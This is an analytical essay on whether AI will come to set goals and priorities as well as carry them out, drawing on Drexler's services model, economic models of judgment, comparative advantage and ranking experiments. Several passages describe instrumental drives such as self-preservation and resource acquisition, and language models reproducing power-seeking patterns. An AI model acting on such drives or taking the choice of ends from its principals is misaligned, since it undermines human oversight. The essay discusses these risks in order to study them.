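# Will people go on deciding what to pursue, or will AI decide that too?

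## What setting goals means and how the services model divides the work

Setting goals means deciding what to pursue, as distinct from carrying it out. As artificial intelligence (AI) carries out more of the work, economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it will also come to decide what to pursue. Some expect people to keep choosing the goals, and expect human judgment to become more valuable as machines do more of the work. Others expect AI to become better than people at setting priorities, as it has at other skilled work. A third group holds that the choice of goals belongs to people however capable AI becomes, because their right to choose doesn't depend on choosing best.

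People who disagree about whether AI will set goals often mean different things by the two phrases they use. "Goal" can mean anything from the relief of suffering to the next step in a laboratory protocol, and "AI will set goals" can mean at least four things.

### Five levels of decision

A final end, also called an ultimate end or terminal goal, is something wanted for its own sake. For example, a charitable foundation's final end might be that fewer children die. If a trustee wanted this only because it was good for the foundation's reputation, that trustee would have a different final end, and saving children would be a means to it.

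The foundation cannot pay to fight every cause of child death at once, so it puts malaria ahead of pneumonia and malnutrition. This is priority setting, which means deciding which of several worthwhile goals gets limited time, money or computing power first. Part of the ranking is prediction, such as estimating how many deaths a given sum would prevent in each case. The rest is judgment, or working out how much each outcome is worth. Even with a better forecast of deaths, the foundation would still have to decide whether saving a newborn counts the same as saving a four-year-old, and how much weight to give children who survive with brain damage.

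Malaria is still too broad to work on, so the foundation has to choose a problem within it. It could pay for bed nets or new drugs, but it decides to look for a vaccine whose protection lasts through early childhood. Choosing well takes what scientists call research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in.

The plan comes next, and it consists of subgoals. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something one pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. The foundation needs a candidate vaccine that is safe in adults, a trial site with enough malaria to reveal an effect, and a regulator's approval. It would drop any of these if the children could get protection some other way. The rest of the work is execution, such as enrolling families, giving injections, and counting cases.

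You move up through these levels by asking "what for?" and down by asking "how?" People in different jobs can see the same item differently. To the manager of a trial clinic, for example, the vaccine is the assignment. The line between a subgoal and an end is also less clear than it looks in the example.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over time by choosing its own actions. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. If the foundation has an AI system run its trials, the system is an agent and the foundation is its principal. The work is meant to help the children, but they are not principals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also asks Claude to help society at large, but society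 is not one of Claude's principals.

### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes in detail how people might keep the upper levels while AI does the rest. Eric Drexler wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had circulated parts of it since 2016. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as many systems that each perform bounded tasks, and called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He was arguing against the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single powerful mind with a goal of its own.

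Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program, since large services use smaller ones. A service typically delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His favourite example is a translation system, which improves as it learns more chemistry, history and psychology, and might come to contain more knowledge about the world than any human translator has. But it only turns one text into another, and its task ends when the translation is finished.

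The services model has room for agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave before the report came out, Drexler (2018) said he would call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. A self-driving car fits this definition, and its goal is to reach the address the passenger gave. Agents of this kind are one useful product among others. But Drexler denied that progress in AI needs a central, all-purpose agent that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable.

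The services model gets its generality from developing new systems on request. Suppose the foundation needs a system that predicts which parts of the malaria parasite will provoke lasting immunity, and nobody has built one. The foundation asks development services for one, and they interpret the request, ask the client questions, suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler counts this open-ended ability to produce new capabilities as general intelligence, although no single system has to have all of them. The development work also consists of bounded tasks, such as building a translator, which is a separate job from translating.

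In the services model, requests start with people. A questioner at the 2018 talk asked whether people must still specify their values before anyone can build an AI that shares them. Drexler replied that the services model replaces that problem with a simpler question, "What do you want to do?"

The services model does not put a person at every step. Drexler separates three human roles: participation is acting inside the research process, where people may slow it down; guidance is setting objectives and assessing results; and monitoring is watching for danger in order to intervene. He thought basic AI research could run very fast if people guided and monitored it without participating. Applications that affect people's lives need far more human involvement, because finding out what people want is part of the work.

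Drexler expected people to keep making the largest decisions, because strategy unfolds slowly enough for a person to choose. Whoever fires defensive missiles or trades in milliseconds is under pressure to let a machine decide, since delay means losing. For strategic decisions, he argued, a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and a person can then pick one with little delay. The options should show different trade-offs between costs, benefits and risks, so that the system need not guess which trade-off its client prefers. Drexler also predicted that senior decision makers will hold on to their authority unless someone forces them out.

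Medical research was one of Drexler's test cases. Other researchers had worried about telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer, since the instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replied that people need not give the whole goal to one system. Different systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model the biology and manage projects. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, helped by AI tools that describe each proposal's likely consequences for people.

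The malaria foundation fits this arrangement easily and shows how far up the five levels the services reach. They carry out the trials and plan most of them, and they can also list vaccine problems and compare malaria with pneumonia by cost and lives. At the level of priorities, AI proposes and the trustees choose, so the boundary between people and machines falls within a level rather than between two. Only the wish that fewer children should die comes wholly from outside the services, and the strongest later criticism of the model concerns that dependence.

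Drexler has kept to this division since. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of his essays, competing AI models generate and criticise plans, people with AI advisers choose among them, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. Assessment of the results then informs "revising both means and ends". That last step gives AI some influence even over goals, since a trial report might persuade the trustees to change what they pursue as well as how they pursue it.

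### Why intelligence need not bring goals of its own

The services model would fail if every sufficiently intelligent system inevitably acquired final goals of its own. Drexler argues that this need not happen, starting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. Drexler uses it to argue that such a machine could also have a limited goal, such as translating a page and then stopping.

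Bostrom also argued that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals, including staying in existence, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observing, around 1990, that even the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals of indefinite scope and duration. But he argues that such subgoals waste resources when a task is limited in both, and that developers who train a system for efficiency will tend to train them out.

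Drexler thinks it seems natural for an intelligent thing to want things because every intelligence people have met came from evolution. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that evolution had to pack writing books, inventing technology and planning strategy into one kind of intelligence that also had drives, whereas engineers could build Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as two separate systems. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler argues that evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that does not preserve itself leaves no descendants. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the objective. He expects the default result to be "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

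Drexler presents this as an argument about what is possible. He writes in *The Resource Frame* that his opponents have to show that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, while he has to show only that some workable designs avoid it. That seems right, but it does not tell anyone which designs companies will choose. Drexler himself thought in 2019 that somebody would probably build all-purpose autonomous agents unless others actively prevented it. Language models also learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and he grants in *The Resource Frame* that they can reproduce those patterns. He attributes this to particular training and design choices, which developers can change, rather than to intelligence itself.

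The argument also leaves open whether AI will choose goals for people, even if it never wants anything itself. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets that people give to digital systems. An AI with nothing like those drives could still tell the foundation to put malaria first if the trustees asked, and they could do as it said.

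### Four meanings of "AI sets goals"

Someone who says that AI will set the foundation's goals may mean that it is *able* to, in the sense that it can rank childhood diseases well enough for an experienced trustee to take the ranking seriously. A fairly simple test can establish this.

A stronger claim is that AI is *better* than people at setting goals. This claim requires a standard for judging what is better, and such standards are scarcer toward the top of the five levels. Researchers can test whether a vaccine protects children. They can check a ranking of diseases years later, if everyone agrees to count deaths. For a final end, it is unclear what anyone could measure without first assuming some other end.

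Whether AI is allowed to set goals is a matter of authority. In explaining the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants the models to pursue autonomously. The models were to follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's stated reason, which did not depend on how well the models would judge, was that if it trained them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for a very large number of people.

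Finally, AI may set goals *in fact*, even when people have the formal authority. The foundation's rules might reserve every decision for the trustees, who then approve the AI's ranking unchanged every year. To find out who really decides, we would need to look at how often the trustees reject a proposal and whether they could give a reason for accepting one.

These come apart in practice. An adviser can be better than the board and have no vote, and a mediocre system can end up in charge because nobody has time to check it. The disputes about AI and goal-setting turn on different meanings:

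| Dispute | Meaning at stake |
|---|---|
| Does human judgment gain value as AI does the work? | Able and better |
| Will AI set priorities better than people? | Better |
| Does choosing ends belong to people whatever AI can do? | Allowed |
| Where do subgoals stop and final ends begin? | In fact: whether a system that picks its own subgoals is already choosing ends |
| Can AI pick research worth doing? | Able, then better |
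| Who chooses the direction of AI-run research today? | In fact |
| Can anyone choose ultimate ends well or badly? | Whether "better" has a meaning for final ends |
| How do AI and human moral judgments compare in experiments? | Better, or better in the eyes of those who rate them |
| Would people keep the role if AI did it better? | Allowed and in fact |
| What becomes of the services model if AI sets the goals too? | Allowed and in fact |

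The same evidence can therefore count against one view but not another. If an AI system reliably picked better vaccine problems than the foundation's scientists, that would weaken the case for expecting human judgment to be the scarce and valuable part of the work. It would not weaken the claim that the choice of ends belongs to people by right, because supporters of that claim don't base it on people choosing better.

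## The case that human judgment gains value as AI does the work

When something becomes cheaper, people tend to want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper flights, for example, raise the demand for hotel rooms. Economists call such pairs complements, and people who expect human judgment to gain value think of it as a complement to AI. If machines forecast, write and build at little cost, someone who knows what is worth forecasting, writing or building can get much more done.

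The idea is popular in the technology industry. In *Why We Like Things*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Celine Nguyen quotes the investor Paul Graham predicting that taste will matter more once anyone can make anything, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling taste "a new core skill". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tells AI researchers that he expects AI to amplify people rather than replace them, and recommends building agency, taste and judgment now. He argues that someone who hurries to get rich instead may miss the best time in history to build those skills. This is partly an argument for hedging, and it has some force even for a reader who is unsure whether AI will amplify people.

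### Prediction, judgment and payoffs

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a 2019 paper by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, turns the idea into a formal model. A decision maker chooses between actions whose results depend on the state of the world, meaning facts outside their control. Each action *x* has a payoff *u(x, θ)* in each state *θ*, which is how good the result would be. Textbook decision theory assumes that the decision maker already knows every payoff and lacks only information about the state. In this model, the decision maker doesn't know the payoffs at first either. Prediction supplies information about the state, and judgment is the effort of finding out the payoffs.

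One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Even if a machine estimates a 5% chance of fraud, the bank still needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

In a simplified version of the model, judgment can become more valuable as the price of prediction falls. Suppose the malaria foundation can either buy bed nets, which are certain to be worth 4 to it, or pay for a vaccine trial. The vaccine has an even chance of working, and the trial is worth 0 if the vaccine fails. If the vaccine works, it will prevent brain damage from malaria but no deaths, and the trustees have not worked out whether that falls within their purpose. They think they are equally likely to value success at 10 or at 0.

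Without further information, the trial is worth 2.5 on average, so the trustees buy nets and get 4. Suppose they first judge what success would be worth. Half the time they conclude that it would be worth 10, which makes the trial worth 5 on average, so they fund it. The other half of the time they buy nets and get 4. Their average is then 4.5, so judgment adds 0.5.

Then they get an AI that forecasts perfectly whether the vaccine will work. Even without judging, they would pay for the trial whenever the AI forecasts success, because an even chance of 10 is better than a certain 4, and this also gives them 4.5 on average. If they also judge, they pay for the trial only when the vaccine will work and they want what it does. They get 10 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages 5.5, so judgment now adds 1.0, twice as much as before.

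The doubling depends on the numbers, however. If success is worth either 14 or 0, judgment adds more without the forecast than with it:

| | Success worth 10 or 0 | Success worth 14 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor judgment | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Judgment only | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Forecast only | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Both | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| **Judgment adds, without forecast** | **0.5** | **1.5** |
| **Judgment adds, with forecast** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

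With a perfect forecast, judgment helps only by stopping the trustees from paying for a vaccine that works but that they do not want. In both columns, this happens a quarter of the time and saves them 4 each time. Without a forecast, judgment helps by giving them a reason to gamble on a vaccine at all, and this benefit is larger when the prize is larger. Judgment is worth the same with or without the forecast when the prize is 12, and worth less with the forecast when the prize is higher.

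The economists' own model has uncertain payoffs in both states. The safe action pays *S*. The risky one pays either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less, and *v* is the chance that it pays *R* in any given state. The model also has two assumptions that the vaccine example drops. First, the gamble is not worth taking until someone has judged it, even if the state is known. Second, without a forecast, the gamble is not worth taking if it is known to pay in only one of the states. Under these assumptions, the gamble would have to pay in both states to be worth taking without a forecast, so judgment that cost nothing would add *v*²(*R* − *S*). With a perfect forecast, only the actual state matters, so judgment would add *v*(*R* − *S*), which is larger because *v* is less than 1.

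In the model, judgment takes time and may not succeed at the first attempt. A forecast saves some of that time, since the decision maker can ignore states that are not going to occur. Agrawal and colleagues describe prediction and judgment as complements as long as judgment is not too difficult. If judgment is too slow to be worth attempting, a better forecast does not make it more useful. But their proof also shows that the two become substitutes when judgment is so easy that the decision maker would work through both states anyway, because faster thinking then saves more time without a forecast than with one.

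Their other papers narrow the claim further. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgment, which is recognising a chance to start or improve something. In its model of tools that replace people's skill at carrying out tasks, only opportunity judgment always gains from better tools. Someone at the foundation would be using opportunity judgment if they noticed that nobody was working on a vaccine whose protection lasts through early childhood. The economic case is therefore stronger for choosing problems than for weighing outcomes, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI can choose research problems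 well.

### Science as a search for understanding

Some scientists defend the human role without claiming that people will keep choosing better than machines. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Nautilus magazine, Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer suppose that machines solve science's practical problems ever faster. They compare this to the arrival of aliens who already know everything people hope to discover. Scientists would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then learn what they know, which might take generations. Some of the aliens' knowledge might not overlap with ours, and people would have to debate what the differences mean. Kempes and Krakauer think the amount of interesting work might even grow.

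Kempes and Krakauer argue that people who expect scientists to become unnecessary are thinking only of useful results, whereas science also seeks understanding. The physicist Iulia Georgescu makes the same distinction in *Science Needs Scientists*, where she describes losing some of her enthusiasm for AI in research. Kempes and Krakauer support it with examples of skills that people still value after technology surpassed them. Chess programs have beaten the best players since 1997, yet more people play chess than ever, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. A Bugatti Chiron could cover a marathon in about 12 minutes, but people are no less impressed that Sebastian Sawe ran one in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds. Quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry in the 1970s, but it recovered by selling mechanical watches as displays of skill.

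These examples make it plausible that people would go on doing science for its own sake, but they are weaker evidence that human judgment will become more valuable to anyone else. Spectators want to watch a person run, but parents who want a malaria vaccine don't mind who chose the research problem. Chess also counts against the economic argument in one respect, since nobody needs a grandmaster to tell the program which move is better. Kempes and Krakauer's case is strongest for questions people ask because they want to understand the answer, since an answer no person understands wouldn't give them that.

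Even there, judging the results could become hard. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the possibility that AI systems will express scientific knowledge in concepts that do not correspond to human ones. The alien analogy assumes that people could catch up with enough study. If they could not, they might still choose which questions to ask but would have trouble telling which answers deserved a follow-up.

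### Where taste comes from

Human judgment can stay scarce only if part of it is hard for machines to copy. The usual candidate is taste, a word with several meanings. At the startup where Nguyen once worked, it covered French New Wave films, designer clothes and colleagues whom others trusted. In current talk about AI, it mostly means selection, or knowing what to make when making is easy. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw it as largely a product of social class. At the Bauhaus, the German design school, it was closer to a trained eye for form, colour and material, which suggests that taste is at least partly teachable.

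Nguyen herself favours the philosopher Hannah Arendt's account, which draws on Kant. In this account, people who call something beautiful imagine how others would respond to it and try to win their agreement, because no proof can compel it. This describes judgments about how much curing a child or proving a theorem is worth better than it describes research taste, which can eventually be tested against results.

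Nguyen notes that her own education resembles the way companies train an AI model. She spent her adolescence looking at vast numbers of posters, magazines and websites, and later got feedback from teachers and colleagues. She thinks people differ from models in their selectivity and their odd personal experiences. A copyright settlement implies that Anthropic's models have read at least 482,460 books, yet Claude Opus 4.8 has not written a story that she enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis, who has almost certainly read fewer. One example of personal experience is that Nguyen orders cardamom pastries because of a former girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish. Another is that the mathematician June Huh dropped out of high school to become a poet, which a collaborator connects with the beauty of his mathematics.

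A peculiar life may well give someone peculiar taste, but that taste may not be better, and other people may not need it. Nguyen's comparison with Davis is also about writing stories rather than judging them, and a poor writer can be a good editor.

A more testable argument is based on tacit knowledge, what people know but cannot fully put into words. A 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?*, lists examples that published papers seldom state, such as why researchers have stopped taking seriously a method that nobody has refuted, and what kind of result would change their minds. According to the post, citation counts help less than one might think.

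Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up in conversation within closed groups of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that language models, which learn from text, cannot get access to that talk, or at least do not yet. In a related experiment, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set up custom models to prioritise selected fringe papers, compared the models' answers with those of experts, and concluded that fringe material easily influences such models. Because the researchers had told the models to favour those papers, the experiment is better evidence of how easily someone can mislead a model than of whether a model can recognise a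 bad paper unaided.

The argument from missing conversations also depends on AI continuing to lack access to them. A laboratory that records its meetings could give a model many of these conversations. A model might also learn unwritten knowledge from the choices people make.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how far this works. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of them from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction. The judgments were real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers voted for. The researchers first tried to predict them with computer programs that check measurable features. They then added criteria written in words for a language model to apply, and finally trained a model directly on the texts and the choices.

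The written criteria were incomplete in every field. They captured at least 85% of the preference that the researchers could predict in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgment, which fits Collins's view that communities hold some tacit knowledge collectively. Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but not to have proved that it consists of tacit knowledge.

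This supports one part of the argument for human taste, that a person who gives an AI system a list of criteria will leave out some of what they care about. It undermines the other part, because the researchers measured the gap by training a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, that learned from people's choices what the written criteria had missed. But the model learned the existing taste of each field. Such a model might do worse on a problem that people in the field do not yet appreciate, which is where a scientist with unusual taste would be most useful.

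### Whether a person has to supply the judgment

The economists' model shows that knowing the payoffs is valuable, but not that a person has to work them out. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume, in a footnote, that only humans can exercise judgment, because AI at the time had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to work out payoffs that reside with people. They also say that people can encode judgment in machines. A self-driving car can act on its forecasts because someone has already decided what it should do in each situation.

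They go on to speculate that people and machines would divide the work according to how often a situation arises. Common situations are worth programming in advance. In very rare ones, where nobody knows the best action, a machine can apply a default as well as a person can. People exercise judgment in the situations between these, and better forecasts let them do so in more cases. But each time people exercise judgment, they create an opportunity to study it and program it, so the demand for human judgment may help to automate it.

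Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist, thinks this has largely happened. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), he argues that an AI model that ranks job applicants or writes a peer review produces competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. He expects other things to become scarce, including verified claims and legitimacy, the social authority that makes people accept a ruling. His examples do show that machines now perform tasks people used to call judgment. But "competent-looking" is a weaker description than "competent", and the shortage of verification he predicts would matter less if the judgments were reliably good.

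Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, replies by separating evaluation from judgment. Evaluation means comparing something with a criterion, and machines are making it cheap. Judgment means deciding which grounds matter, and authorisation means deciding whether they justify committing money or people. These need not become cheaper when evaluation does. A company that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, but it would still have to decide what counts as suspicious. More evaluations also do not always provide more evidence. Hill cites a study in which nine AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

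This distinction explains why easily produced ratings do not settle what to do, but it does not rule out machines doing the higher activities. An AI system can propose which grounds matter, just as it can propose a ranking. Authorisation, in Hill's sense, depends on authority, which a person can hold without being good at deciding. Theories that tie judgment to having something at stake also do not show that people decide better. Hill describes one, by West and Cosimano, in which judgment means accountable action under uncertainty that cannot be removed. A trustee who could lose a seat on the board meets that condition more easily than a program does, but that risk does not improve the trustee's ranking of diseases.

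Some supporters of the view accept that the advantage may be temporary. In *The Eternal Complement* (2026), published on a platform that OpenAI runs for its authors' personal views, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski expect taste to become scarce at first, as AI lets one person do what used to take an organisation. They argue that once AI produces many insights and research directions itself, the shortage could move back to laboratories, factories and energy. The foundation would then have more good vaccine ideas than trial sites, and another person with good ideas would add little.

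A better reply to the objection is that if the payoffs are meant to reflect what the trustees value, the trustees remain the standard for checking them, however capable AI becomes. A model trained on their past decisions might predict whether they would count the prevention of brain damage, and might do so better than a newly appointed trustee. But its prediction is correct only when it matches what the trustees would conclude after thinking it over. They would therefore keep a part in the work, though possibly a small one, since they might need to answer only a few hard questions a year while the AI extrapolates to everything else. This reply would not persuade someone who thinks that the trustees can be mistaken about what a child's health is worth, and that a machine might get closer to the right answer.

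## The case that AI will set priorities better than people

People who expect AI to get better than humans at setting priorities usually argue from history. Economists and engineers have repeatedly named skills that machines would not acquire, and machines later acquired many of them. If ranking childhood diseases or choosing which vaccine problem to work on is one more skilled task, anyone who expects people to keep doing it has to explain why it differs from those earlier skills.

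### Machines taking over task after task

The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "task encroachment" for the way machines gradually and unpredictably take over tasks that people used to do, often across the boundaries experts draw. One influential boundary, from 2003, separated routine tasks, whose rules people can state, from non-routine tasks, which rely on tacit knowledge. Software now diagnoses some medical conditions as accurately as doctors, although diagnosis seemed safe by that test because doctors pressed to explain a diagnosis soon appeal to instinct. The software often works by comparing a photograph with many thousands of earlier cases, so nobody had to write down the rules behind a doctor's instinct.

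Susskind argues that a machine can match people at a task without doing it the way they do. This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. If the malaria foundation's trustees rank diseases by an intuition they cannot explain, that means only that a machine would need a different method.

A more recent example is prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests so that an AI model gives useful answers. Around 2024, journalists were calling it the durable profession of the future. Su (2026) recalls in *“Taste” Will Not Save You* that this seemed a safe inference, since engineers were writing more prompts and good ones were hard to write. Then the models improved until careful wording hardly mattered. Su expects the same to happen to taste, in the sense of deciding what to build. He suspects that some people use the word for whatever AI cannot do yet, and that others mean something only a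 human could have by definition. He grants that if taste means knowing what millions of people will love, anyone with the taste of Steve Jobs will become more powerful than ever. But he has worked with many product managers who thought they had such taste, and he thinks none did.

*Taste Is Not a Moat* is an essay by a software engineer who used to design systems while AI wrote the code. Within a few months, the engineer was leaving more and more of the design to the model too, because it was right more often than wrong.

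Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains why such gaps tend to close in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He says AI companies measure what each model does badly, collect tasks that show the weakness, and train the next model on those tasks. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed they always would. According to Amodei, companies fix nearly every such weakness, often within months.

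All this is evidence against confident claims that a skill is permanently human. It is weaker evidence about any particular skill, because a trend may not continue. Su complains that believers in prompt engineering extended a trend to infinity, and he recalls a 1980s school project in which he calculated that humanity would run out of drinking water by 2000. The claim that AI will learn to set priorities because it has learned so much else also extends a trend. Whether that trend continues depends on what made the earlier skills learnable.

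### What comparative advantage leaves for people

Susskind sees three limits on how many tasks machines would take over from people, even if machines could do every economically useful task more productively. He calls them general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits.

General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should specialise in the work that requires them to give up the least. Susskind imagines that Lionel Messi is the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent knitting would be an hour away from football.

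The same reasoning seems to give people the job of setting priorities. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 trial plans or 20 priority lists, and a person can make one of either:

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in an hour | 100 | 1 |
| Priority lists in an hour | 20 | 1 |
| Plans given up to make one list | 5 | 1 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to make a list, it could make five plans, while the person could make only one. If the person spends an hour making a list, the AI saves three minutes and can make five more plans. If the person spends that hour making a plan instead, the AI saves 36 seconds, which is enough for only one plan or a fifth of a list. So the person should make the lists and the AI should make the plans, which is the division of work many people hope for.

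A person with a comparative advantage in making lists may still earn very little. If an hour of the AI's time costs $2 and a list from it costs $0.10, nobody who would be satisfied with that list has a reason to pay a person more for one. A person who takes an hour to make a list can therefore earn at most $0.10 an hour. If the AI became ten times faster at both tasks and still cost $2 an hour, the person would have the same comparative advantage but could earn at most $0.01 an hour.

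In October 2024 Amodei accepted that comparative advantage would keep people relevant for a while. He argued that as long as AI does only 90% of a job better, the remaining 10% makes people more productive and better paid. He expected this to end once AI became good enough and cheap enough at nearly everything. *The Adolescence of Technology* adds that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile. In the example, the person's list saves the AI three minutes. If briefing the person and reading the list takes the AI four minutes, it would do better to make the list itself. Amodei is less certain about how far this will go in practice. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls lasting, significant job loss a decent possibility and says that the speed of the technology may overwhelm comparative advantage.

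In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He derives a ceiling on pay from this model: a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replicate what the worker does. In the example, a list takes a twentieth of an AI-hour, so at $2 per AI-hour the most a person could earn for making it is ten cents.

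Restrepo also explains why AI would come to set priorities, even though a simple reading of comparative advantage suggests that people would keep that work to themselves. Suppose every ten plans need one priority list, and ten people make ten lists an hour. That is enough for 100 plans, which a single AI can write in the same hour. If there are a thousand AIs, the other 999 would have nothing to do unless some of them made lists too. Restrepo calls such work a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and he gives decision making as a likely example. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well.

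Wages need not be tiny in Restrepo's model. The ten cents comes from the assumed price of $2 for an AI-hour. If demand for computing power pushed that price to $2,000, a list would be worth $100. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI existed, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Under his theory, the price of computing will set the pay for human judgment, however rare good judgment is among people.

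The ceiling also applies only where an AI's list is an acceptable substitute for a person's. Susskind's preference limits cover tasks that customers want a human to do. They may admire a painting partly because a person made it, or want someone at a deathbed who can feel what they are going through. He suggests people might also want a human leader to reflect on a company's big decisions. Moral limits cover tasks that people believe a human ought to do, such as sentencing a criminal. A donor could hold either view about the malaria foundation, and so refuse the ten-cent list.

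Susskind doubts that people will keep preferring human judgment if AI gets much better results. He thinks it unlikely that patients will always choose a human doctor no matter how good AI becomes at diagnosis. Restrepo similarly argues that few people would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Moral limits on AI hold up better, but only if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants a human to decide because human reasons are easier to follow would have to reconsider if AI could explain its decisions better than doctors do. The argument that people have a right to choose their own ends avoids this problem.

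The trustees also differ from the person in the example in that they set priorities because they control the foundation's money, not because they were hired for their speed. Cheap lists would threaten the pay of their advisory staff long before threatening the trustees' own authority.

### Why priority setting looks learnable

Setting priorities leaves records that machine learning can use. The foundation has minutes of its meetings, applications it accepted and rejected, and later figures on which projects worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models on 11,488 pairs of research ideas labelled by which one did better. But the foundation's record seldom shows what the rejected projects would have achieved, and an AI that learned from it might learn the trustees' blind spots too.

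AI can also compare far more options than a person can. Ranking 30 projects by comparing every pair requires 435 comparisons. Ranking 1,000 that way requires 499,500, which would take one person about four working years at a minute each. Boards cope by cutting the list early, so most options get only a quick look.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether this advantage produces better rankings. They used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so neither people nor models could know the results. Each language model read anonymous summaries and picked the project more likely to raise money in every pair, then did so again with the order reversed. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

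The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the money the projects later raised, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. The best model ordered 79% of pairs of projects correctly, and the best investor ordered 67% correctly.

When the researchers averaged the best model's ranking with the best investor's, the score fell to 0.67. Garry Kasparov once argued that a person working with a chess program would beat a program alone, but Susskind doubts that a human now adds anything to such a team. Averaging two finished rankings is a crude form of teamwork, though, and Csaszar and colleagues leave open whether people and models could do better by working together from the start.

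The experiment is good evidence that AI can already rank some uncertain options better than experienced people, but with only 30 projects, the best model's lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The managers also did much better at picking out the few projects that raised the most than at ranking the whole list. Their top five raised 85% of what the actual top five raised, about as much as the picks of several leading models. The best investor's top five raised 50%. A foundation that can fund only a few projects would care more about that result than about the overall correlation.

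A record of past results does not always make it possible to learn which choices will work. The software company Squoosh studied A/B tests, in which a business shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and counts which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) reports that a model picking the winners of 330 such tests scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically reliable results, it may have done no better than guessing. A more expensive model did no better. Knowing which kinds of change had usually won before barely helped predict the next test.

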